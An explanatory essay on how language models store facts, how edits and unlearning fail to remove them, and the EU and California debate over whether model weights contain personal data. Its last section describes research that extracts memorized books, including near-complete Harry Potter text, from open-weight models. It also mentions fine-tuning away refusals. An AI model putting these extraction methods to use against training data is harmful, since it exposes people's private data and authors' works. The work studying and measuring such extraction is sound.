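# Where a neural network keeps its knowledge, and whether finding it helps to change it

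## What a language model stores, and four questions about it

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Given the words "Michael Jordan plays", such a model will very probably continue with "basketball". This is correct, and the three words don't supply the answer, so it has to come from the network. But the model's files contain no sentence about Jordan, only billions of numbers. Regulators, courts and researchers disagree about the sense in which those numbers contain the fact.

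### From a prompt to the next word

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer adds something to every vector. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token's vector separately. Numbers called weights, or parameters, determine what both parts do. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever a user types, while the model computes new hidden states for every text.

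*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) follows an idealized version of the Jordan example through these parts. Attention carries the information "Michael" to the vector for "Jordan". An MLP layer detects the combination and activates a direction in the vector space that stands for the man Michael Jordan. That activation brings in associations that were not in the prompt, such as playing basketball and belonging to the Chicago Bulls. Attention in a later layer moves these associations to the last token, "plays". The model then uses that token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

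The fact enters through a matrix multiplication. Let *x* be the vector inside the MLP layer and *W* the matrix of weights that it meets. The output is

*y* = *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + … + *x*ₙ*w*ₙ,

where *w*ᵢ is the *i*-th row of *W*. If the entry *x*ᵢ stands for Michael Jordan and is large, the output includes a large multiple of the row *w*ᵢ, and if that row points towards basketball, the network has recalled the fact. In the simplest case a single weight would carry the association. Real models are messier, because they represent far more features than they have neurons, and the association then links two directions in the vector space and spreads over many weights. Beckmann adds a complication that bears on the whole dispute. One can read the same multiplication column by column, as a way of detecting patterns in the input, and on that reading the weights specify what to look for and store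 nothing to retrieve. The arithmetic is identical. So neither "the weights are only numbers" nor "the weights store facts" follows from the equation alone, and rival definitions of containing a fact have to draw on something else.

The probability a model assigns to an answer of several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the question and the tokens before it. A chatbot usually chooses each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get different replies.

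### How training leaves a fact behind

During training, the model predicts the next token of a real text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. In principle every weight moves a little at each step, and the process runs over trillions of tokens. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes this procedure for the general public and adds that the models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on".

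The description of training is uncontroversial, but the statement about copies does not follow from it, since many slight adjustments towards the same passage can add up to weights that reproduce it. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), an essay by A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, argues, contrary to OpenAI, that training data a model has memorized are in the model, and that memorization does not happen only when a user types an adversarial prompt.

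For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), researchers inserted new facts into the training text of OLMo-7B, an open model, and measured the probability of the right answer after each training step. The probability rose when the model was trained on the fact and fell during training on other text, but part of each gain remained, and the gains accumulated. Frequency therefore matters a great deal. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the training text and the probability that an OLMo model recalls it correctly. A model should therefore be more likely to recall Jordan's sport, which appears in a vast number of documents, than the occupation of a private citizen with the same name, which may appear in only two.

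### Facts, texts and database rows

Researchers commonly write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays, basketball) or (France, capital, Paris). A database can store each triple as a row with its own address, so an administrator can find the row and change "basketball" to "baseball", or delete it, without affecting the rows for Larry Bird and Magic Johnson. A network has no such address for a fact. The weights that help produce "basketball" after Jordan's name also help produce many other continuations, and training built them up from many documents at once. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for making models forget, true removal often requires changing all the parameters, and full, irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee.

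A triple also differs from the sentence that expresses it. A model may be able to recite a paragraph about Jordan word for word, which is verbatim memorization, or answer questions about him in any wording, which is factual knowledge. A model can have the first without the second. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) trained models on invented biographies, then taught them to answer questions about some of the people. Models that could reproduce the biographies still struggled with questions about everyone else. Larger models and longer training didn't help, but training text that retold each life in several forms did. These were small experimental models, but the distinction holds for large ones too. It matters in court because copyright protects the wording of a text but not the facts in it, while privacy law covers a fact about a person in any wording.

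### The model and the product around it

ChatGPT is a product, and the model is one component of it. EU law makes the same distinction: under Recital 97 of the AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a model becomes an AI system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) notes that laws such as the AI Act seek to give model providers and system providers different obligations.

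It also matters to anyone who tries to infer what the weights contain from a chatbot's replies. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a comparison of memory in brains and in language models, lists several places where information may sit: the weights, the hidden states, the text currently in front of the model, and external memory. A chatbot with web search could take Jordan's sport from a page it has just fetched. OpenAI uses a separate crawler for ChatGPT's search, and, as Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024) explains, the company does not train its models on what that crawler collects. ChatGPT's saved memories of a user are also a product feature, with separate controls in the settings.

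A chatbot's failure to answer can also mislead. At the start of December 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off any conversation in which the name "David Mayer" came up. 404 Media's *Not just David Mayer* found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect, and that the error appeared even when a user asked the chatbot to read "reyam divad" from right to left. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that OpenAI soon fixed the problem for Mayer but left other names blocked without explanation. The error looks like the work of a filter outside the model. The reversed-name prompt did not contain the name in readable order, so the filter presumably acted on the output, after the model had begun to spell the name. The error therefore doesn't show that the weights stored nothing about these men.

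### Four questions

Disputes about whether a model contains a fact tend to run four questions together:

1. Can anyone get the fact out of the model?
2. Does an identifiable part of the network carry it?
3. Can an engineer change it and leave the rest of the model as it was?
4. Can an engineer remove it?

The answers have legal and practical consequences. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. If a model's weights hold such data, a person may be able to demand that it be corrected or erased in the model itself. Under copyright law, a model that contains a protected book may count as a copy of it. If a chatbot states a falsehood about someone, that person needs to know whether the company can correct the model or can only stop it from answering.

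Extracting a fact is the easiest of these to test, but a failure to extract it proves little. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) gave three open models about 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model. They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's hidden states whether a proposed answer was correct, and compared its rankings with those based on the model's output probabilities. The classifier separated right from wrong answers better, by a relative 40 percent on average, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. For 9 percent of the questions, it ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Recognizing an answer is easier than producing it, so this is a generous test of knowledge. But the researchers trained the classifier on other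 questions, so it could not have learned the answers from its training.

A model may recall a fact readily without storing it in a single place. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that Merkel's vector must pass through to produce that answer. They bypassed layers by substituting hidden states from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model then output "English", at least one of the bypassed layers was necessary. In their worked example, skipping straight to layer 5 fails, but skipping to layer 4 succeeds, and from there the search can skip to layer 8. Most facts required several layers, often not adjacent, and when the researchers blocked those layers, a second set deeper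 in the network could produce the same answer.

Other evidence favours a tidier picture, in which single neurons correspond to particular people or places. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched MLP layers for neurons that respond consistently to one such entity. They found one for Barack Obama in an early layer of the model Qwen2.5-7B. When they reversed the neuron's activation and tripled its strength, the model's recall score for facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of 200 such candidates, 131 passed this test. The researchers also replaced names with a placeholder and switched on the matching neuron. On questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was then among its five most likely next tokens in 63.3 percent of cases, compared with 1.8 percent when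 they switched on the wrong neuron. The effects were weaker in the six other models, and the 200 entities were all popular.

The two results are compatible if the neuron gives access to information that many layers then supply, and Yona and colleagues describe it as such an access point. This also shows why finding a part that matters does not yet let an engineer change a fact. Turning down the Obama neuron impairs recall of facts about Obama in general, so an engineer cannot use it to correct his birthplace without affecting recall of his wife's name. The layers that localization methods single out also tend not to be the best ones to edit. An experiment in 2023 established this mismatch, and Hochman and colleagues attribute it to the several steps that recall requires.

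Engineers can nevertheless change single facts with methods that rewrite weights in one or a few MLP layers. After such an edit, a model will complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium". In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether the original fact was still in the model. They trained a mask, a pattern of zeros and ones that deletes some of the weights in the edited layer, to undo a large set of edits made with two common methods, ROME and MEMIT, and then applied it to edits of other facts. The mask deleted between 4.5 and 15.3 percent of the layer's weights, and the three models again ranked the original answer above the edited one for 68 to 82 percent of these new edits. The mask cannot have supplied the original answers, because it only deletes weights and was trained on different facts. The old associations must have survived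 the edits, which had overridden them with a stronger signal. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) reports a similar result without any change to the weights, using a specially trained prompt that brought back about 80 percent of the original facts in its test set.

Removing knowledge requires more than changing an answer, and researchers disagree about what counts as removal. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates removing the influence of training data on a model's parameters from suppressing what appears in its outputs, and warns that people who conflate the two will misjudge how far unlearning can help with legal compliance. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "unlearning" for removing that influence. Let *D* be the training data and *F* the part to be removed. Unlearning is exact if it produces the same distribution of models as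 training from scratch on *D* without *F*; the comparison is between distributions because training involves chance. Refusals, filters and edits all fail this standard, no matter how reliably they suppress an answer.

The definition sets strict requirements for data but does not directly address facts. Suppose a sports magazine had its profile of Michael Jordan removed from *F*'s companion texts by full retraining, at enormous cost.

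In that case, *F* contains only the profile, and the company trains a new model on everything else. The new model fully meets the definition, but it will still complete "Michael Jordan plays" with "basketball" because thousands of other pages state the same fact.

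## The Hamburg regulator's case that weights hold no personal data

In July 2024 the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, the regulator for one of Germany's sixteen states, argued that language models contain no personal data. Its ten-page discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, does not bind courts or other authorities. The GDPR counts storage as a form of processing, so if the weights hold personal data, everyone who keeps a copy of them needs a legal basis for doing so.

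### Three theses and what they concede

The Commissioner defends three theses:

1. Storing a language model is not processing of personal data, because the model contains none.
2. People cannot direct their rights of access, correction and erasure at the model. They can direct them at the input and output of the system around it.
3. Developers who train on personal data must comply with the GDPR, but a breach during training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

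Much of data protection law still applies under this view. If a company's chatbot gives false information about someone, that person can still ask the company to disclose it, correct it and in some cases erase it, at least in the chatbot's input and output. Developers still need a legal basis for training on personal data. The Commissioner also advises companies that run a model on their own servers to install filters against attacks that extract personal data. This advice is consistent with the first thesis, since an output can be personal data even if the model that produced it is not.

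The exemption lets a company keep the file of weights without any duty under data protection law. Under the third thesis, the company may also use a model that another company trained unlawfully.

### Tokens and letters

The argument starts from how a model splits text into tokens. The German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") becomes eight tokens: "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and the full stop. None of these is about Mia Müller. "M" also occurs in "LLM", and "ogen" in "personenbezogen" ("personal", as in "personal data"). The Commissioner concludes that the model does not store her name anywhere and has only learned that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does, as in "Mühe" ("effort").

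The same reasoning would wrongly exempt an ordinary text file from the GDPR. A file that reads "Mia Müller has lied" stores a number for each letter, and the number for "M" is the same as in "Monday". No single letter relates to Mia Müller, but the file contains the accusation because of the order of the letters. So even if tokens are meaningless fragments, that doesn't show that a model contains no personal data. It also matters whether anything in the model determines their order.

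A model does differ from a file here, because the file records the order position by position, while the model only computes a probability for each possible next token. But given the right opening words, those probabilities can favour one particular continuation at every step, and then the weights determine the sequence as surely as the file does. Finding out whether this happens for a given sentence requires testing the model, since an example about tokenization cannot show it.

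The Commissioner next places the model's learned knowledge in its "embeddings", which position tokens in relation to each other. The word usually means the table of starting vectors, one for each token, which is a small part of the model. Llama 3, which the Commissioner mentions, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The version with 70 billion parameters gives each token a starting vector of 8,192 numbers, so the table holds about 1.05 billion numbers, or 1.5 percent of the model. Most of the rest are the weights of the attention and MLP layers, which link "Michael" to "Jordan" and to basketball, and the paper describes neither kind of layer. Leaving them out makes a model look like a table of which fragments tend to be neighbours. A transformer can tell one Müller from another, which such a table could not, because it takes all the preceding text into account.

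The paper may be using "embeddings" loosely to mean everything the model has learned, since it refers to billions of parameters. If so, the technical slip matters little to the argument, which depends on a legal claim about what those parameters represent.

### Whether a pattern relates to a person

Information is personal data only if it "relates" to someone. The Commissioner reviews the cases in which the Court of Justice of the European Union has found such a relation. They concern IP addresses, exam answers, an official's memo on a residence application, vehicle identification numbers and a string of characters that records a user's consent to advertising. The Commissioner argues that the data in each case represent a person's identity, characteristics or circumstances, and that their function is a "targeted association", which tokens and the learned relationships between them lack. On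 this argument, nothing in a model relates to a person, so whether the model holds personal data would not depend on what means anyone has for identifying people.

"Mü" and "ller" are a convenient example for this claim because German texts mention so many Müllers that the link between the two tokens reveals nothing about any of them. But suppose that several web pages gave a private citizen's name followed by her phone number, and that a model trained on them now completes the name with the number. This is also a correlation between tokens, but it arose from text about one person, and anyone who has the number can call her. Calling something a pattern therefore doesn't settle whether it relates to a person.

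Some technical evidence also counts against the claim that training strips out references to individuals. Yona and colleagues found an Obama neuron that comes close to a targeted association, although they published two years after the Hamburg paper and tested only famous names.

The legal test is also broader than the paper acknowledges. In *Nowak*, the exam case, which the Commissioner cites, the Court held that information relates to a person if any one of its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. The draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national authorities agree common positions, add that the link need not be apparent and may take some processing to reveal.

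Denmark's data protection authority had already reached the same conclusion as Hamburg in October 2023. It reasoned that an AI model, like a statistical report, is the result of processing personal data but does not itself contain any. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, reply that nobody can query a statistical report with a person's name and get personal data back. The comparison is also weak because statistical reports are not always anonymous. In an example from the EDPB, a company publishes the total salary of its engineers, €550,000, and an internal report reveals that there are six of them and that the five in one team cost €480,000. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

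### Encryption, compression and the Golden Gate Bridge

Some critics had compared a model's weights to encrypted text, which remains personal data for anyone with the key. The Commissioner rejects the comparison in a footnote because no key restores a model's training data, whereas encryption matches plaintexts to ciphertexts one to one, so the right key restores everything.

This is correct, but it refutes only the comparison. A JPEG file also permanently discards part of the original image, and a JPEG of someone's face is still personal data. Nolte and colleagues use this example to argue that the format of information does not matter under the GDPR, and they liken training to compression. A model that has lost nearly all of its training text may still hold some data about some people. The dispute is about whether it does, and the fact that the whole text cannot be recovered is irrelevant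 to that question.

Another footnote cites Golden Gate Claude, a May 2024 demonstration by the AI company Anthropic, as evidence that nobody can make specific adjustments to a model's parameters without risking its overall functioning. Anthropic's researchers had found a pattern of activity inside their model Claude that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. They held this pattern far above its normal level while the model ran, and the chatbot then brought up the bridge in reply to almost anything. But they changed only hidden states and left the weights as they were, so the demonstration is no evidence about what happens when someone adjusts the weights. If anything, it is evidence against the paper's position, because the researchers had found something specific to a single named object in a model that supposedly captures only general patterns.

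Better evidence on this point existed in 2024, since researchers had been rewriting single facts in the weights for two years, with measurable side effects. Even if such changes were impossible, it would not follow that weights hold no personal data in the legal sense. A phone directory on a CD-ROM contains personal data even though no one can alter its entries.

Nolte and colleagues argue the opposite. They take an editing experiment to demonstrate that models store personal data and that engineers can edit it. The model GPT-J completes "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump", and they used the editing method MEMIT to change the answer to "Macron". The edited model gave the new answer to this prompt, and its answer to an unrelated question about the Eiffel Tower did not change. When they asked about the president in different words, it still answered "Trump". The answer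 "Trump" before the edit is already good evidence that the model had the information. The edit adds less evidence, because changing certain weights can impose a new answer whether or not those weights held the old one. The response to the reworded question suggests that the old answer was still in the model.

### The effort of an attack

In a second argument, the Commissioner accepts that attackers have made models reproduce training data, but denies that this makes the data personal in law. The argument relies on *Breyer*, a 2016 judgment of the Court of Justice. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, had objected that federal government websites stored visitors' IP addresses. The government could not identify a visitor from an address, but the visitor's internet provider could. The Court held that the address is personal data for the website's operator if the operator has legal means of getting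 the provider's information, for instance by going to the authorities after a cyberattack. The address is not personal data if the law prohibits identification, or if identification would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, so that the risk of it is insignificant in reality.

The Commissioner applies both exceptions to extraction. An attack requires expertise that the average user lacks. The attacker must also compare the output with the training data, which developers rarely publish, to know that the model did not invent it. One research team put the cost of an attack at 200 dollars, but the Commissioner says this covers only the 25 million queries, not the expertise, the working time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. Overcoming a developer's safeguards might also be a crime under German law.

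The comparison with the training data is the weakest part of the Commissioner's argument. A researcher needs it to prove that a model has memorized something, but a stalker who obtains a phone number can call it without making that comparison. The point about invented answers has some merit, and an example in the EDPB's draft guidelines supports it. Someone infers the salaries of all employees in an organization, but only one result is reliable, and they can only guess which. The EDPB does not count this as a successful identification. For the same reason, a model that mixes one real phone number with a thousand plausible fabrications might not count as identifying anyone, provided that the numbers are hard to check.

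The rest of the argument has become weaker. Later experiments have extracted long passages of books from models that anyone can download. Users can often get public figures' data simply by asking a model, without any attack. In the draft guidelines, the EDPB expects AI agents to further reduce the time and cost of identifying people. It agrees that people can generally be assumed to obey the law, but evidence of weak enforcement or earlier breaches can rebut that assumption. A ban in a contract, such as a model's terms of use, does not count as a legal prohibition.

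### What can be said for the paper

The paper's conclusion is too general, but the Commissioner is right that a true statement about a person in a model's output does not prove that the model stored it. The EDPB makes the same point with a simpler example. One can infer from "Green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, and that inference is personal data about Connor even though the original statement is not. Similarly, a model may output that Mia Müller speaks German even if her name was not in its training data.

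The practical worry behind the paper is also serious. If every model with a trace of someone's data counted as personal data for everyone who held it, a student who downloaded one would take on legal duties towards people she could not list. To answer a request for access, she would have to guess which prompts might bring out the data. Nolte and colleagues admit that these rights are hard to implement, but argue that the law still applies. This is persuasive as a reading of the current law, but it gives legislators little reason to keep the law as it is.

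Finally, people are usually harmed by what a chatbot tells others about them, and companies can correct or block outputs far more easily than they can change weights. A rule that attaches duties to outputs therefore gives companies duties they can fulfil. But it leaves a gap when someone takes the weights and runs them without the filters.

### The European Data Protection Board's answer

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. In December the EDPB answered in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such a model does not always fall outside it.

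The EDPB holds that a model can never be anonymous if its purpose is to provide data about people in the training set, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it. For all other models, it reasons that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. This information is stored in mathematical form and may differ from the original data, but someone may still be able to extract it. If anyone can do so with means reasonably likely to be used, the model is not anonymous. Since research shows that extraction is possible for some models, authorities have to assess each model individually.

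A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data went into the training:

- the likelihood that someone extracts that person's data directly from the model
- the likelihood that someone obtains the data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident

The EDPB uses "direct extraction" chiefly to mean deducing data from the model itself with little or no querying, whereas computer scientists usually use "extraction" for attacks through a model's outputs. Filters can lower the likelihood of obtaining personal data through queries, but they do nothing against a person who has the weights. That person could, for example, train a classifier on the hidden states, as Gekhman and colleagues did, to recognize correct answers that the model never gives.

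This standard differs from the Hamburg position in several ways. A claim of anonymity fails if someone can obtain even one person's data, and the relevant means include those of outsiders who get hold of the model unintentionally. The company has to document its claim, and a test against known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. Nolte and colleagues call the standard "a very high bar to clear". It is hard to see how a company could show that a model trained on a large part of the web meets it for every person mentioned there.

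The EDPB also avoids the question of where in the network the data might be. It defines retention by what data someone can extract from the model, so an authority can apply the test without knowing anything about embeddings or MLP layers. But the result then depends on who is trying to extract the data.

### One set of weights, several holders

The Court of Justice confirmed this dependence on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name and kept the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, objected that the agency had not told the shareholders and creditors about Deloitte. The Court held that coded data may be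 personal for the agency and anonymous for a recipient who cannot identify the people who wrote the comments. But the duty to inform depended only on the agency's own position when it collected the comments, and for the agency they were personal data.

Nolte and colleagues had suggested that data in a model resemble pseudonymized data, which they took to be personal data regardless of who holds them. After the judgment, that is no longer true for every holder. The judgment also gives some support to Hamburg's argument about effort, because a particular company may now argue that it has no realistic way of getting at anyone's data. But it does not support Hamburg's main argument, that a model contains no information relating to people, whatever means anyone has.

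On 7 July 2026, the EDPB adopted draft guidelines that incorporate the judgment. It opened them to public comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), anonymity depends on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with it. Under these rules, the same set of weights can be anonymous for one holder and not for another.

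The Hamburg argument about effort is least plausible for a developer, which has the training data and unrestricted access to the model. It can search the data for a name and test what the model has retained. Under *EDPS v SRB*, a developer also can't justify failing to inform people about its use of their data by saying that a later recipient won't be able to identify them.

A deployer might be a hospital that runs a model on its own server to summarize documents. It has the weights but not the training data, and it can limit access to a few employees. In Opinion 28/2024 the EDPB accepts that an internal model may call for less testing than a public one, so the hospital may be able to show that the weights are anonymous for it. A cloud company that merely hosts the model for the hospital would have to judge whether the weights are anonymous from the hospital's perspective. A business that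 only sends queries to another company's model has no copy of the weights to assess, and its duties concern what it sends and receives.

Someone who downloads an open model can fine-tune away its refusals, read its probabilities directly and attack it without limit. Many downloaders have neither the skill nor the interest, and the weights could be anonymous for them, but the publisher cannot rely on this. Under the EDPB's draft, data are personal for the transfer, and indirectly for the sender, if the transfer is reasonably likely and one cannot rule out that the recipient has the means to identify people. The EDPB cites a case in which the Court judged a press release from the perspective of investigative journalists because they were among its intended readers. A developer that releases weights to the whole world would presumably have to consider its most capable downloaders, while the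 Hamburg paper considers the average user.

The draft mentions AI models only briefly. It groups them with data that represent correlations between elements of the original information, and it treats prompting as a way to draw inferences from such data. An inference counts against anonymity if it is about an identifiable person, may affect that person's rights and interests, and could not be drawn from general knowledge without the data in question.

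To check the last condition, the EDPB describes comparing the supposedly anonymous data produced from the original dataset with that produced from the same dataset without anything about John Smith. For a language model, the process that produces this data is training, so the comparison is between two models. If an inference about Smith works equally well from both, it draws on information about the population at large. If it works only from the first, the first relates to Smith. For example, models trained with and without Mia Müller's data would both predict that she speaks German, but only the model trained with it would be likely to give her phone number.

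This is a much better test than the one about tokens, because it separates what a model has learned about a person from what it has learned about people like her. It is also very expensive, since *A*(*D*′) requires a new training run for each person, as exact unlearning does. The EDPB would prefer to trace how the inference arises, and describes the comparison as a substitute when the process is too opaque. For a language model, tracing would mean finding the parts of the network that produce the answer. If neither method is possible, a company may try to show that the inference could have come from general knowledge.

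### The proposal to change the definition

While the EDPB was drafting, the European Commission tried to make the GDPR's definition of personal data depend on who holds the data. Under its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law from November 2025, information would not have been personal for one organization merely because another could identify the person. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed this. They wanted the definition to "say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They also objected to letting the Commission decide by implementing act when pseudonymized data stop being personal.

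The member states sided with them. Their compromise text in the Council of the EU deleted both changes and proposed a separate article on pseudonymization. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reports that, under a September version, pseudonymized data would not be personal data for an organization that cannot identify the individual. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) confirms that it keeps the existing definition. Negotiations on the final law can begin only once the European Parliament has settled its own position.

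Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, had complained in June that the Council was leaving more of the interpretation to the same regulators whose broad readings had made reform necessary. That fairly describes the outcome for language models. The new article would settle little about weights, because pseudonymization works by keeping a key to people's identities apart from the data. A model that has memorized a phone number responds to the person's actual name, so there is no key to withhold. The weights' status depends on whether the holder can extract the number, and the EDPB's two likelihoods remain the most specific guidance on that.

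### California's shorter answer

California's AB 1008, which the governor signed in September 2024, amended the state's Consumer Privacy Act to clarify that personal information can exist in many formats. These include paper documents and "abstract digital formats", such as compressed files, encrypted files and AI systems that can output personal information.

The Hamburg argument about tokens and embeddings does not apply to California's wording, because the test is what a system can output. The clause does not mention the effort involved or the holder's perspective either. But because it applies to AI systems, it covers a chatbot that outputs a phone number from a web page, even if the model's weights contain nothing about the person. California's law also excludes much publicly available information from its definition of personal information, whereas the GDPR protects personal data that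 are already public. A model that recalls a private citizen's occupation from a public web page might therefore hold personal data in Hamburg under the EDPB's test, but no personal information under California law.

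## Extracting books from models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested how often 14 models with published weights could continue a book word for word. They used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. They drew 100 of the books at random and chose the other 100, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

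### The probability of a passage

The test slides a window of 100 tokens along each book, ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 overlapping windows for *The Great Gatsby*. In each window, the first 50 tokens serve as the prompt, and the researchers measure how likely the model is to continue with exactly the next 50. They do this without having the model generate any text, by feeding it the true passage and multiplying the probabilities it gives to each of the last 50 tokens.

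The probability of a 50-token passage falls quickly as the probability of each token drops. If every token has probability *q*, the passage has probability *p* = *q*⁵⁰, which is about 0.36 when *q* is 0.98 but about 0.005 when *q* is 0.9.

To turn this into a number of tries, note that one try fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For this to reach a chosen level *c*, the number of tries must satisfy

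*n* ≥ log(1 − *c*) / log(1 − *p*).

| Probability of each token | Probability of the 50-token passage | Tries for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.36 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 580 |
| 0.871 | 0.001 | about 3,000 |
| 0.2 | 10⁻³⁵ | about 3 × 10³⁵ |

At a billion tries per second, the last row would take hundreds of millions of times the age of the universe.

The formula comes from *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024), which proposed it as a replacement for a cruder test. Researchers had usually let the model pick its most probable token at every step and checked whether the result matched the training text. This yes-or-no test can miss passages that the model is able to produce. In one of the paper's examples, the model Pythia 12B gets the first 36 tokens of a passage right but ranks the correct 37th token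 second, so it picks the wrong one and never returns to the correct text. If the model chooses tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, it produces the whole passage 16.2 percent of the time. A user would need about six tries on average, and 17 for a 95 percent chance of getting the passage at least once.

The difference is large in practice. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia on 10,000 emails from its training data, all from the energy company Enron. For the 2.8-billion-parameter version, the yes-or-no test found 1.3 percent of the emails extractable, while unlimited tries would extract 9.04 percent.

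### One book almost entirely, most books hardly at all

Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if the model would reproduce it with a probability of at least 0.1 percent. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one such passage. For Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, coverage is 96.3 percent. It is still 90.9 percent with a threshold of 1 percent, 75.4 percent with a threshold of 10 percent, and 43.3 percent with a threshold of 50 percent. The same model has memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*.

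But coverage is below 2 percent for most of the 200 books, even with Llama 3.1 70B. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta, it is under 0.4 percent in every model at thresholds of 1 percent and above. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3. That average is accurate but nearly useless to an author, because it combines a few books that the model memorized almost entirely with thousands that it barely memorized at all.

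How much of a book can be extracted depends on the model as well as the book. At the 1 percent threshold, coverage of *Harry Potter* is 90.9 percent in Llama 3.1 70B, but 25.5 percent in the earlier, similarly sized Llama 1 65B and 0.4 percent in Pythia 12B. All three models' training data included Books3. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* is 49.1 percent in Llama 3.1 70B, but 3.9 and 5.8 percent in two models of similar size from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

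High coverage doesn't show that someone could extract the book, because the test uses real text from the book as prompts, and a reader would need about half the novel to recover the other half. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter* from its first few words, "Mr. and Mrs. D", using a search procedure that looks for the most probable continuation and always returns the same result. After those words, the model was given only its own output and the chapter headings, which the program inserted because the model tended to stop at chapter breaks. This produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting. This is an extreme case, as the researchers say, but it refutes the general claim that a model can hold only patterns too abstract to reproduce a work.

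### Why luck does not explain the high values

The table shows how unlikely a model is to reproduce a long passage by accident, although one that chose words at random could in principle produce any text. In ordinary prose, several words could plausibly come next at many points, and each such point lowers the product of the token probabilities. A 50-token passage can only reach a probability of 0.36 if the model is almost certain of nearly every token, including those where a good writer could easily have chosen another word.

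To measure how predictable unfamiliar prose is to a model, Cooper and colleagues also ran their test on books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training had ended. One was Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵, a trillionth of their threshold. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The test picked out only four short passages, including one from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama, both of which appear widely online.

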